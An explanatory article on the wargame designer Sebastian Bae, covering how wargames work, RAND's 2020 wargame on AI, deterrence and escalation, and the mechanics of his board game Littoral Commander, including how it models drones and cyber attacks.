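# Sebastian Bae on wargaming AI, future warfare and military decision-making

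## Who Sebastian Bae is and how wargames work

Sebastian J. Bae designs wargames at CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US Navy and Marine Corps. A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. His best-known work is Littoral Commander, a board game about a hypothetical war in the Indo-Pacific. When the US Army's Mad Scientist programme asked wargamers for their views in spring 2024, they named it more often than any other game, according to the notes to the programme's *Taking the Golf Out of Gaming with Sebastian Bae* (2024). Bae and eight co-authors also wrote *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 study by the research organisation RAND of how AI might affect crises between armed states. His essays and a book he edited are mostly about how people learn from wargames and learn to make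 them.

### Career

Bae served six years in the Marine Corps infantry, deployed to Iraq in 2009 and left as a sergeant. According to CNA's *Sebastian Bae*, he holds a bachelor's degree in peace and conflict studies from the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's in security studies from Georgetown University. He earned the master's after leaving the Marines. On his portfolio page, Clippings.me's *Sebastian Bae*, he says he specialized at Georgetown in violent non-state actors and counterinsurgency, and describes himself as a columnist for Best Defense at Foreign Policy magazine.

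Bae came to wargaming by accident. In *Just Let Them Compete*, Bae (2018) recalled that his first employer in the field wanted him for his writing on national security and his Marine background, though he had never worked on a wargame. He learned on the job to combine storytelling with his knowledge of the military and commercial board games, and he thought this was the normal route into the profession. By October 2018, when the essay appeared, he was a defense analyst at RAND. In a RAND report on the Marine Corps' own wargaming, Wong, Bae and colleagues (2019) recommended quick games with small groups and formal design training for the staff.

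Bae began teaching in the same years. In an essay on wargaming at universities, he writes that Georgetown's programme in 2018 consisted of two Sunday seminars a semester. His graduate course, Basics of Wargaming, followed in 2019. Its students research, design and run their own educational wargame. A student wargaming society was a few weeks old in January 2020. Georgetown's *Sebastian Bae* page still listed him as an adjunct assistant professor in July 2026.

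Bae moved from RAND to CNA sometime between an article of 8 March 2021, which lists him at RAND (Bae and Kearney, 2021), and *Forging Wargamers*, where the editor's biography lists him as a research analyst and game designer at CNA (Bae, 2022). In October 2024, the hosts at Army Mad Scientist introduced him as a research scientist and senior game designer.

### How a wargame runs

In *Forging Wargamers*, Bae uses the definition of a wargame given by Peter Perla, a veteran designer who wrote a standard book on the subject. Perla's wargame has four parts: an artificial setting, a simplified conflict, human decisions, and consequences that the players must deal with. US joint military doctrine has nearly the same definition. Appleget, Kline and Burks quote the doctrine to correct a mistake they find common in the Department of Defense, where many people think a wargame is a computer simulation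 that produces numbers. Unlike a simulation, a wargame cannot run without people making choices.

The designer starts from a question and writes a scenario that sets out who is fighting, where, with which forces, and what each side wants. The players then divide into teams, called "cells" in professional games. Defense News' *Marine wargames offer a look at the future and fuel dissent* (2024) gives the usual colours as blue for one's own side, red for the enemy, white for the umpires, and sometimes green for allies or civilians.

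A turn goes roughly as it did in the Landing Force War Game, which the Marine Corps ran from the 1960s. *Promise Unfulfilled* (Bae and Brown, 2021), a history of the Corps' educational games, describes four steps. The teams planned, individual players sent orders to their units, the white cell worked out what happened, and the players received some of the results, for instance as an intelligence report. Neither side had a full view of the other, so each had to act on guesses.

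The third step is adjudication, or deciding the outcome of the players' moves. Umpires can do it by rules and dice, by expert judgement or by computer, and each method has drawbacks. The Landing Force War Game used detailed rules, flow charts and combat results tables (charts that turn the odds of an engagement into losses). It was realistic, but 24 hours of simulated fighting took about six months to play. Expert judgement is faster, but the players have to trust the expert. Computers can handle very large games. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes a recent one at the US Naval War College with over 700 participants and nine 20-hour days of play, in which computer models were central to adjudicating combat. But James Sterrett, who runs simulation education at the US Army's staff college, warns in his foreword to Bae's book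 that players learn little from a result when they cannot see how the computer reached it.

A wargame needs an opponent who thinks, but it doesn't have to be big. Bae uses one that takes about 20 minutes. William McCarty Little, who ran the Naval War College's first game in 1889, spoke of "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", and Bae and Brown use that test to rule out some very elaborate exercises. From 1931, Marine officers worked through yearly problems about seizing or defending island bases, with landing timetables, gunfire schedules and lists of medical stores. As far as the surviving documents show, nobody played the enemy, so Bae and Brown count these as planning exercises.

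An invented game for two players and an umpire shows the whole sequence. Blue has an armed drone on patrol over a strait, and Red has a missile launcher on the coast. Each turn, Blue's commander sets the drone to either "ask first", which means it must radio for approval before it fires, or "free to fire", which means it attacks any launcher whose radar comes on. Red's commander chooses whether to keep the radar off, switch it on as a warning, or switch it on and shoot. Both write their choices down in secret. If Red shoots, the umpire rolls a six-sided die. Blue loses an "ask first" drone on a 1, 2 or 3, because asking takes time, but a "free to fire" drone only on a 1.

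Blue's commander looks at those odds, one in two against one in six, and frees the drone to fire. Red's commander decides to give a warning. The umpire doesn't need to roll the die. The radar comes on, and the drone attacks, destroying the launcher and killing its crew. The second turn begins with Red deciding whether to hit back.

When play ends, the group discusses the game. Blue explains that the odds seemed to settle the matter, and Red says nobody on its side had thought a radar could look like an attack. In *Mr. Sebastian Bae on Wargaming*, a 2022 interview in Air University's Wild Blue Yonder, Bae said this discussion is as important as the game and should fill a good part of the day. As a teacher, he hardly cares who won, except that competition brings players back.

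### What a game can and cannot show

Designers build games like this to produce information for research or policy (analytical wargames) or to give players practice in making decisions (educational wargames). Appleget and colleagues add a third, "experiential" kind, but group it with the educational one because both are meant to benefit the player. The same rules can serve either purpose, and the Marine Corps used its Landing Force War Game for both. The organisers change who plays and what they keep afterwards. For research, they would recruit experienced officers for the drone game and record their reasons for delegating the decision to fire, while for a class they would recruit lieutenants and let them play it again.

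At a workshop he gave in 2023, Bae told students that wargames suit questions about decisions, not technical ones such as how an air defence missile would perform against an intercontinental missile (*Thinking Like a General*, Georgetown Security Studies Review). The drone game shows why, since its one-in-six figure was set at the start and so cannot be a finding. The same caution applies to serious research. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) altered the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game so that players could fight with remotely operated or fully autonomous vehicles. Such a game can show how commanders might use those vehicles, but the researchers had to assume how well the vehicles shoot.

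One game is not a forecast either. In the 2022 interview, Bae compared a single game to a single data point, because one can draw a line through it in any direction. If the rules of the drone game were changed so that Blue lost an "ask first" drone only on a roll of 1, Blue would no longer have a reason to delegate. If the drone could tell a warning from an attack, the launcher would survive. The rules could also stay the same while a more cautious Red player left the radar off. All three games would have the same scenario as the first, but the first turn would not have to end with the crew dead.

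The players can matter as much as the rules. Bae described a game about a Pacific war in which two Marines from the same cohort, who had attended the same lectures, each commanded a carrier group. One was so afraid of Chinese ballistic missiles that he stayed outside their range, missed most of the fight and later lost his carrier group. The other decided that he could do nothing from that distance and went in, which worked in that game. Bae concluded that the group had something worth arguing about, not that boldness is right.

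Researchers can learn more by running many games and changing one thing. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis games run as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the organisers varied what the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. If the groups then behave differently, chance and personality become less likely explanations. But the scenario is still an assumption, and repeating the game does not test it.

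The doubt about educational wargames is whether the practice they provide works. Bae (2023) argues in *Put Educational Wargaming in the Hands of the Warfighter* that these games are valuable because players face hard decisions repeatedly, and fail at some, before anyone's life depends on them. He is clear that the games do not predict the future. He cites the British unit that used games to teach convoy commanders during the Battle of the Atlantic. Writers on the subject most often cite Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said that the Naval War College had played the Pacific war so often beforehand that nothing in it came as a surprise.

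Yet Bae warned in the Wild Blue Yonder interview against relying on such testimony, because an officer who credits the games may have forgotten what a good professor taught him. He admitted that formal evaluation of what military players learn was "sadly understudied", and he wanted surveys that followed students through their schooling. He believes that civilian research on learning through games also applies to soldiers. That is plausible, but his case for educational wargaming depends more on this belief than on measurements.

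### Autonomy, deterrence and escalation

"Uncrewed" and "autonomous" mean different things, though people often confuse them. An uncrewed system is a vehicle, vessel or aircraft with no person aboard, but a pilot may be steering its whole course from a thousand miles away. An autonomous system selects and carries out some actions without a human command for each one. Systems can have different degrees of autonomy. The drone on "ask first" may fly its own route and find its own targets, but it has a human in the loop, a person who must approve the action before the drone takes it. A designer could add a middle setting on which the drone fires unless its operator stops it in time. On "free to fire", the drone shoots without anyone reviewing the shot.

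None of these settings requires AI. A very simple device could follow the rule "attack any radar that comes on." AI is used when the software has to judge something, such as whether the radar is aiming a missile or only searching the sky.

Deterrence is persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected loss exceed the gain. Suppose an attacker would gain G from an attack, would lose C if the other side retaliated, and puts the chance of retaliation at p. The attacker should hold back if p × C is greater than G. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, any p above one in five is enough. Because p is the attacker's own estimate, a country may be fully able and willing to strike back and still fail to deter an attacker who doesn't realize it.

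Signalling is the attempt to change that estimate through actions or words meant to show an opponent or an ally one's intentions and resolve. It matters most in extended deterrence, which means deterring attacks on an ally, because the attacker must believe that one country would fight for another. Stationing soldiers on the ally's territory is a common way to make this believable. An attack would probably kill some of them, and their government would then find it hard to stay out.

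Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It can be deliberate or inadvertent, meaning that the side causing it did not intend it. In a clear example of inadvertent escalation from the drone game, Blue wanted to protect a machine and killed a launcher crew.

Theories of deterrence developed around people trying to judge each other's intentions. A writer for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, argues that with autonomous weapons, humans must also deter machines, and machines must deter humans and each other. In the drone game, Red meant the radar as a warning to Blue's commander, but it reached the drone first, and the drone's rule did not distinguish between a warning and an attack.

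## The RAND wargame on AI, deterrence and escalation

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* uses a full wargame to study misunderstandings of this kind. RAND lists Yuna Huh Wong first among the nine authors and Sebastian Joon Bae last. The seven between them are John Yurchak, Robert Button, Aaron Frank, Burgess Laird, Osonde Osoba, Randall Steeb and Benjamin Harris. RAND does not describe Bae's part, though he may have helped with the game. The findings belong to the whole team.

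The team wanted to know what happens to deterrence when machines make some of the decisions. In *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), a RAND interview about her work, Wong asked more bluntly whether a crisis can escalate as fast as machines make decisions when they set the pace. The study deals with conventional conflicts, and the team called it exploratory.

### How the game unfolded

The team set the game in a future where China dominates the region and the United States, Japan and South Korea work together to counterbalance it. All four countries have AI and autonomous systems. A writer for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation read the full study and described the game's events in order.

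China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders, but the carrier was not modern enough for the loss to matter much. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China watched but took no action.

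China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The move bewildered the American players, who saw no point in it. When the blockade failed, China escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their autonomous aircraft.

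No one had yet died when the United States and Japan decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus. The fleets defended themselves but took damage and casualties, then withdrew beyond missile range, and China declared victory. The game stopped there, but the American side said it would next have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

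Wong and her colleagues had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would care or even notice. This held for a few moves. Wong recalled that it was "a different game" after the first human deaths, which "really raised the temperature."

### Crewed and uncrewed forces

The team concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. China could attack the cargo ship and the aircraft without killing anyone, so its players may have thought the risk was low.

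In the previous section's formula, a target with nobody inside can lower the attacker's estimate of p, the chance of retaliation. With the same gain of 10 and loss of 50, an attacker who puts p at one in two expects to lose 25 and holds back. If the attacker thinks that nobody will fight over a machine and puts p at one in ten, the expected loss is only 5, and the attack looks worthwhile. If China's players reasoned this way, they underestimated p. The other side retaliated against a target with people inside.

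Pilots have treated a real drone in much the same way. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed after a collision. According to *Uncrewed but Confident*, a War on the Rocks essay by the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart, the fighter's actions would have violated the US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had carried a crew. But having a crew aboard does not always prevent dangerous encounters. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American spy plane, and the Chinese pilot died.

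The RAND team also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. This seems to conflict with the claim that crewed systems deter better. If soldiers reassure an ally because an attack would probably kill some of them, uncrewed systems should reassure it less. Both findings could be right if allies and opponents pay attention to different things. An ally may focus on how many ships and aircraft the United States has sent, while an opponent considers how Washington would react to losing one. The team said only that uncrewed and autonomous systems "could affect" the ability to reassure allies.

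The matter is more pressing now than it was in 2020 because American planners want large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems to offset China's rate of military production. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) treats such systems as a key part of deterring an attack on Taiwan at a feasible cost. RAND's finding does limited damage to this plan, because the drones are supposed to reduce the attacker's expected gain by making an invasion fail, and they can do that even if nobody minds losing them. The finding is more worrying for a single drone on patrol near a disputed island, which could not stop an attack and deters only if the attacker fears what would follow.

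Uncrewed systems may also help to keep a crisis under control. In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Shugart suggests that they could serve as a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, because a government can risk them without risking lives. Shugart works with the report's publisher, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, a Washington think tank unconnected to Bae's employer, CNA), and ran a tabletop exercise on this with Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, which reported the results in 2024, describes a crisis set six years ahead in the South China Sea. The United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions, and both powers deployed large forces of uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and small submarines.

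In RAND's wargame, the players escalated beyond attacks on uncrewed machines, moving from a cargo ship to patrol aircraft and then to a crewed submarine. Perhaps a government under less pressure would have stopped at the aircraft. But attacking machines as an intermediate step can stabilize a crisis only if both sides agree on how little a machine is worth, and in this game they evidently did not.

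### Autonomy settings as signals

Players in the RAND game put their systems on different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. A commander who lets a weapon fire without human approval gives up a chance to back down, much like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window so that the other driver knows he can't swerve.

The journalist Joshua Keating discusses a historical version from the political scientist Michael Horowitz in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). If President Kennedy had programmed weapons to fire on any Soviet ship that ran the American blockade during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviets had believed it, they might have been less likely to doubt his resolve. But Kennedy would have had to trust the weapons not to make a mistake.

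In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it. Autonomy is mostly a matter of software, and CNAS lists whether a system is autonomous or remotely controlled among the things another country cannot easily verify. A government can announce which it is using, but it could be bluffing.

In the exercise around the Senkakus, it is also unclear whether China held back because the missile defences were on full autonomy or because it had no plan to attack. Missile defences are also a mild threat, since they mainly endanger whoever fires first. The game is decent evidence that players will use autonomy as a signal, but much weaker evidence that the signal works.

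Wargame players do not always give AI full control. In autumn 2025 Keating took part in a Hoover Institution wargame in which a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. They had to advise President Xi on whether to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The hub had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. According to Keating, all the groups kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

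The Hoover players required a human order before their system could fire, whereas the missile defences in RAND's game were fully autonomous. The choices were not the same, though. The Hoover players were deciding about a new and untested hub that would coordinate a whole fleet, while warships have had semi-autonomous air defences for decades. The Hoover script then had the hub malfunction and kill American troops despite the players' precaution. Because the organisers wrote that event, it is not evidence of how often such systems fail, but it does make players deal with deaths that happened even though they had been careful.

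### Machine speed

RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong told RAND that the machines escalated "in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage."

In the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 percent of its value within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another without anyone stepping in. It recovered in less than an hour. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official whom Keating cites, fears a military equivalent, in which one side's software responds to the other's before anyone understands what is happening.

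Burgess Laird, one of the study's nine authors, developed the argument separately in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), which concerns a confrontation between the United States and Russia and does not report on the game. He describes two dangers of speed. A country that expects a sudden attack by autonomous weapons may strike first because it fears being too weak to retaliate. Once a war starts, the fighting may also move too fast for leaders to exchange messages or consider a way out.

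The nonproliferation scholar Stephen Herzog gave Keating an example of how software could cause this while doing its job well. In his example, the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed missile from very far away, and the launch fails. A battle management system then picks a submarine just off the Chinese coast to strike the target instead. The choice is efficient, but China now has seconds instead of minutes to work out whether it is under nuclear attack.

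Such a moment is hard to find in the Sasakawa writer's account of the game. The crisis escalated through a blockade, a submarine campaign and a decision by the United States and Japan that they had put up with enough, all of which people had time to think about. The writer says the crisis escalated because the machines' behaviour was hard to understand and attacking an uncrewed target came too easily.

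The missile attack at the end would have been fast, but missiles create a reason to hurry with or without AI. As Shugart points out in the CNAS report, a smaller navy that fires a surprise first salvo may become the larger navy within minutes. The events therefore support Wong's point about surprise better than the point about speed.

Laird himself thought policymakers should worry most about military operations that a nuclear power could mistake for the start of an attack on its arsenal. In his example, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to drive a Russian invasion force out of the Baltics. Because Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, Moscow could make that mistake, whatever the operation's speed, and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons while it still can.

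### Mixing humans and machines

The RAND team also considered how escalation depends on who makes the decisions and who is in danger. By the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, the team thought it safest to have mostly people deciding and mostly machines on the battlefield, because people can stop to reconsider and have less reason to retaliate when the loss is a machine. The most dangerous arrangement is to have mostly machines deciding and mostly people on the battlefield, because machines act unexpectedly and the losses are human lives.

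The United States and Japan mostly fought in the safer way and China in the more dangerous one. China let AI direct much of its campaign, but the submarine its opponents sank had a crew. However, the safer way left the United States and Japan reacting to China, which largely decided when the conflict would escalate.

This idea is useful, but one game could not establish it. China was also the country that set out to impose its will on the region, so it might have escalated under any arrangement. Running the scenario again with the arrangements swapped would help separate the two explanations. Human judgement also did not prevent the first deaths, since people on the more cautious side decided to sink the submarine.

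The team also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. In a scenario from Laird's essay, one side slows its attacks to show restraint or make room for talks, but the other side's weapons, programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity, treat the lull as a chance to advance. They could also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack, as the drone did with Red's radar.

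In the game itself, the clearest misunderstanding ran the other way, with people unable to make sense of a machine. A human commander who sent one destroyer to one port might have meant it as a limited warning, and an opponent could have considered what that commander was likely to want. The American players had no such basis for guessing Laoshi's objective. The worry about de-escalation remains plausible, particularly for weapons that follow fixed rules, but it rests more on reasoning like Laird's than on the reported events. Researchers have begun having LLMs play crisis games to study whether a system that can read a diplomatic message would do better.

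### How well the findings hold up

The team ran its game before LLMs became widely used and had no real Laoshi to test, so people had to decide how future machines would behave. Keating reports that the American military has since used AI in its recent operations in Venezuela and Iran, and that the general commanding US forces in South Korea regularly consults ChatGPT to help with command decisions. An AI adviser was perhaps the most fanciful element of the game in 2020, but it now looks like one of the more ordinary ones. The study's questions are more relevant as a result, though that doesn't make the one-destroyer blockade a good prediction of what a current model would recommend.

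Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that such questions have a general answer. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), she objects to the hype about AI transforming deterrence and compares AI to electricity, which armies use for many different purposes. In the RAND game, "AI" covered an adviser, missile defences and aircraft that hunted submarines. Laoshi's bad advice is a reason to be careful with AI advisers, but it is little evidence about the aircraft.

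Lonergan also argues that the same property of AI can both help and harm deterrence. A threat works only if the opponent believes that defiance will be punished and that giving way will bring safety. Autonomy and speed can make the punishment more credible but also harder to stop, which leaves the opponent less reason to give way. AI could also make deterrence more reliable by supplying more accurate information about an opponent's forces and intentions, provided that the AI itself is reliable. RAND's main findings include no similar benefit. Her essay contains no new experiments, and she offers its claims as propositions for others to test.

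CSIS's 2023 crisis games, which varied what players knew about a rival's AI, had already provided a partial test. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' overall strategy. This counts against the idea that AI changes everything as soon as it enters a crisis, but it does not refute RAND's findings, because knowing that a rival has AI is different from having to interpret what the rival's machines have just done.

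The RAND team recommended more work on deterrence theory and further wargames at the operational and strategic levels. It also wanted planners to assess, before a real conflict, whether new systems and new ways of using them are likely to cause escalation. It thought past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly forces or civilians could help people understand technical failures.

Shugart's proposals are more concrete and include standard signals for uncrewed vehicles, a way to indicate that an operator has lost control of one, and a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard. The experts in his exercise concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refuses. Shugart told Breaking Defense that they would give up little by doing so, since the United States would probably program its vehicles to follow such rules anyway.

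Such rules could prevent a collision from turning into a crisis. Shugart accepts that they cannot restrain a government that means to escalate, and that either side might drop them in a serious crisis. They would probably not have saved the submarine crew in the RAND game, because China chose to attack shipping and the United States and Japan chose to sink the submarine.

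## Littoral Commander and its model of uncrewed forces

Littoral Commander begins after deterrence has failed. American and Chinese forces are fighting over a strait or an island chain in 2040 or later, and each side tries to find and hit the other first. Both can use drones, uncrewed boats and hackers, and the Chinese command network runs on AI.

### From Fleet Marine Force to the Baltic

Bae started the game in 2020 as a pandemic project and called it Fleet Marine Force. He wanted Marines of all ranks to try out Force Design 2030, the Marine Corps' plan to reorganise for missile warfare around coasts and islands. In *Designer Diary*, Bae recalls building the first prototype mostly in PowerPoint, in about six months. He then collected 252 feedback forms from testers, one of whom found the long-range missiles "too easy and too long-legged". He cut or simplified ideas he was fond of, and calls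 the submarines that remain cartoonishly simplified.

Military units had received more than 90 prototypes of the game by February 2022, according to The Players' Aid's *Interview with Sebastian Bae, Designer of Littoral Commander* (2022). Bae said in the interview that he changed the game's name mainly because of the Marine Corps' trademark office. Many publishers did not want an educational military game, but the Dietz Foundation did, and it released Littoral Commander: Indo-Pacific in 2023 after three years of work.

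The Marine Corps' college for enlisted leaders adopted Littoral Commander as its capstone wargame. The Expeditionary Warfare School, which teaches officers, has also used it, and Bae reports that tactical units play it often. Navy Times' *What if Russia invades the Baltic* (2025) also lists the British and Australian armies, the German Bundeswehr and the Philippine marines as users. Hexwar's *Littoral Commander* describes a digital edition for military schools, in which human players control both sides and the software logs every decision for later discussion.

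In the rulebook, Bae says that the game is not a US government product, that no government body owns or funds it, and that it represents his views alone. He also thanks staff at Marine Corps University for support that he writes made the game possible, so people inside the Corps helped him make a game about its own reform. Marine schools use the game, but he does not count this as an official endorsement.

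### How a turn works

This account uses version 2.8 of the rules, from the second printing. A turn represents about two hours of fighting. Each hexagon on the map is 20 km across, and each counter represents a single ship or a ground unit ranging from a section to a company. Two to six players divide into two teams and take turns in team order, first one side and then the other. A player normally has three action points. One point lets a unit, or a stack of units in the same hexagon, move and fight, move and hide, or move and resupply. Players can also use a point to play a card.

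All units start face down, so the opponent sees a counter but not what it represents, and some counters are decoys. A ground unit that acts can turn over the enemies in one neighbouring hexagon. Ships automatically reveal other surface ships within five hexagons, or 100 km. Players can fire missiles only at units that are face up, and a unit that fires turns face up.

Robert Engen, in *Wargame Review*, an article for the Australian Army's research centre, describes "over-the-horizon hunters and prey" who rarely fight at close quarters. One of his players said, "We used to fire to enable manoeuvre. Now we manoeuvre to enable fire."

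Combat uses 20-sided dice. A unit with a combat value of 12 hits on a roll of 12 or less, so each die has a 60 percent chance of hitting. Each die uses one unit of ammunition and represents roughly four to six missiles. The defender decides how many interceptor dice to spend before anyone rolls, and each successful interception cancels one hit. With n attacking dice of value V and m defending dice of value W, the attacker averages n × V/20 hits and the defender averages m × W/20 interceptions. The remaining hits reduce the target's hit points, and most units have two hit points.

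Bae took this from the salvo model of Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who wrote a standard book on fleet tactics. Hughes subtracts the defender's ability to stop missiles from the attacker's ability to deliver them, then compares the remainder with how much damage the ships can take. Bae based the combat values on the work of the military researcher Trevor Dupuy, who scored weapons by the casualties they cause. Bae then adjusted the values after testing, but Engen still finds some of them opaque.

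### What the machines cost and do

Capabilities from outside a player's own units all come on cards, which each team buys with a budget of command points. In the Luzon Pass scenario, each team has 15 points. Bae told The Players' Aid that a card's price reflects how hard the capability would be for a battalion commander to get. Small drones and special munitions cost one point, and assets from national agencies or other services usually cost five.

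Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame SITREP 230524 N2 Intel* (2023), a post on a wargaming blog, counts the cards in each category. Information operations, which include hacking and jamming, are the largest group, with 35 American and 33 Chinese cards. There are 23 American and 25 Chinese cards for strike weapons. The table lists some of the cards, with costs and effects taken from the rulebook and the blogger's own play.

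| Card | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| V-BAT reconnaissance drone | 1 | Moves around the map and reveals enemy units |
| CH-901 Swarm (Chinese attack drones) | 2 | Six dice that hit on 12 or less, only in the host unit's own hexagon |
| Tactical Cyber Attack | 3 | On 12 or less, reveals every unit in one hexagon and stops them acting or defending against missiles that turn |
| MEF Information Group | 4 | Among other uses, degrades the enemy's network on 11 or less |
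| Offensive Cyber | 4 | On 13 or less, stops the enemy playing cards for the rest of the turn; usable once per game |
| Cyber Exploit | 5 | On 14 or less, makes friendly cyber cards likelier to work that turn; usable once per game |
| Tactical Network | 0 | Starts in play; two or three successful cyber or jamming attacks lower the team's missile and interceptor values by 4, and four or more lower them by 7 |

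The game also includes quadcopters, uncrewed ground vehicles, armed uncrewed helicopters and underwater vehicles that attack like submarines. A team can launch uncrewed boats from a port, move them five hexagons and fire. An uncrewed fighter can cancel up to four enemy aircraft cards. Enemy fighters spot it only on a roll of 4 or less, compared with 6 or less for the ordinary Combat Air Patrols card.

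American infantry platoons carry loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. The platoon rolls one die for long-range attacks, which hits on 6 or less at up to nine hexagons, or 180 km. The tester's complaint about long-range weapons was reasonable, though this range may seem ordinary by 2040. Engen objects to the cyber cards, some of which he considers closer to science fiction than to anything armies now have.

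### A drone finds a target

The rulebook gives a detailed example of a missile exchange. It starts when a Chinese reconnaissance drone flies over an American rocket artillery section in the mountains. An American air defence section is close enough to shoot the drone down, with a 65 percent chance of success using one interceptor die and 88 percent using two. But shooting would turn the air defence section face up, so its commander holds fire, and the drone reveals the rocket section.

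A Chinese rocket unit now attacks with two of its three dice. Its combat value is 14, but the mountains reduce that to 12. The American air defence section reveals itself after all and defends with two dice of value 13. The targeted American rocket section has about a 73 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 4 percent chance of being destroyed. In the rulebook's example, the Chinese player rolls 8 and 12, both hits. The American player rolls 11 and 16, which stops one of them. The rocket section loses one of its two hit points.

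The Chinese unit has revealed itself by firing. If it stays within range, on open ground and without air defences nearby, the American section can fire back with three dice of value 12 and has a 65 percent chance of destroying it. The Americans might have done better to attack the Chinese network first. Two successful hacks would have cut the Chinese unit's chance of a hit from 60 percent per die to 40 percent.

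Shooting at an enemy sensor can be worse for a unit than being seen by it. In the rulebook's sample turn, a Chinese destroyer reveals itself to shoot down an American satellite. Two rocket units then attack the destroyer with nine dice, and it and a ship beside it defend with 13. The attackers should average 6 hits and the defenders 7.5 interceptions, but the attackers roll eight hits, the defenders roll six interceptions, and the destroyer sinks. The destroyer should sink only about one time in twelve, so a class that played this turn once could easily underestimate missile defence.

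The rules have also changed. In Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame SITREP 230704 N3 Ops* (2023), the blogger's V-BAT finds a Chinese mechanised infantry platoon, an air strike halves the platoon's strength, and a destroyer then destroys it. He was using version 1.7 and gave the platoon four hit points. Version 2.8 lists two, so the air strike alone would have destroyed it.

### Who decides

Players choose every target in Littoral Commander, including those of uncrewed systems. The rulebook mentions "autonomous weapons" as one kind of attachment, but a player still decides where they go and what they shoot at. The uncrewed boats need an action point the first time they act, and after that they can move and fire once a turn without one. This could represent a machine that needs less supervision, but Combat Air Patrols work the same way. A player must even announce how many dice to use for missile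 defence, which the players in RAND's deterrence game set to full autonomy.

Landmines come closest to acting alone. They go off without an order when an enemy unit enters or leaves their hexagon, rather like the drone in the first section that attacked any radar that came on. But the player who laid them picks the victim, and they never harm the wrong side. Bae assumes that future mines can tell friendly, civilian and enemy ships apart, and he says he did so for simplicity. That is reasonable in a game that beginners have to learn quickly, but it rules out the mistake people worry about most with autonomous weapons, which is attacking the wrong target.

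AI has an even smaller role in the game. China's Tactical Network card describes a sophisticated AI that links sensors to "autonomous decision-making", and the American card describes a system for connecting the services' networks, but the two cards have the same effect. When hackers damage the Chinese AI, China's forces shoot less accurately. Unlike the AI adviser in RAND's deterrence game, the Chinese AI never proposes a foolish plan or misreads an opponent.

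The rules on public opinion also differ greatly from that study. A team gains on the Influence Meter by sinking ships, destroying three or more units in a turn or seizing the initiative, and loses by firing on towns. Cards and markers do not count, so nobody gains or loses support by shooting down a drone. Submarines do not count either, although sinking one was the turning point in RAND's game. Players can learn a lot from Littoral Commander about hiding from drones, but very little about whether attacking one would start a war.

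### Bae on drones and the war in Ukraine

In his interviews and posts about the game, Bae treats uncrewed systems as one item among many. He told The Players' Aid that he wanted people to explore everything from cyber attacks to hypersonic missiles and uncrewed systems, and that he wasn't offering a single picture of the future. He is more interested in how a force finds its target and gets a weapon to it. On Sapper Studio's website, he praises another designer's game for penalising the side that sends more electronic transmissions. Bae does not mention drones there, but the point applies to remotely piloted ones because they depend on such transmissions.

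The second volume, Littoral Commander: The Baltic, came out in 2025, with Nick Wernert as co-designer. In it, American forces fight a Russian invasion around 2030, and its 277 cards include drone strikes and laser air defences. Bae was already working on a European volume with Russian forces when The Players' Aid published its interview with him on 7 February 2022, about two weeks before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the project did not begin as a response to that invasion. In the same interview he described the card system and the duel between missiles and missile defences.

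Other people have drawn the comparison with Ukraine. The Navy Times reporter sees the war's central dilemma in the game, where a unit must fire to destroy the enemy but reveals its position by firing. Engen sees a battlefield saturated with sensors, as in Ukraine, but with platoons and companies instead of brigades. Bae himself spoke to Navy Times about a "cat and mouse game" and about when to fight and when to hide. The Baltic volume keeps the pattern of hiding, searching and striking, and there is no sign that he rewrote the rules because of the war.

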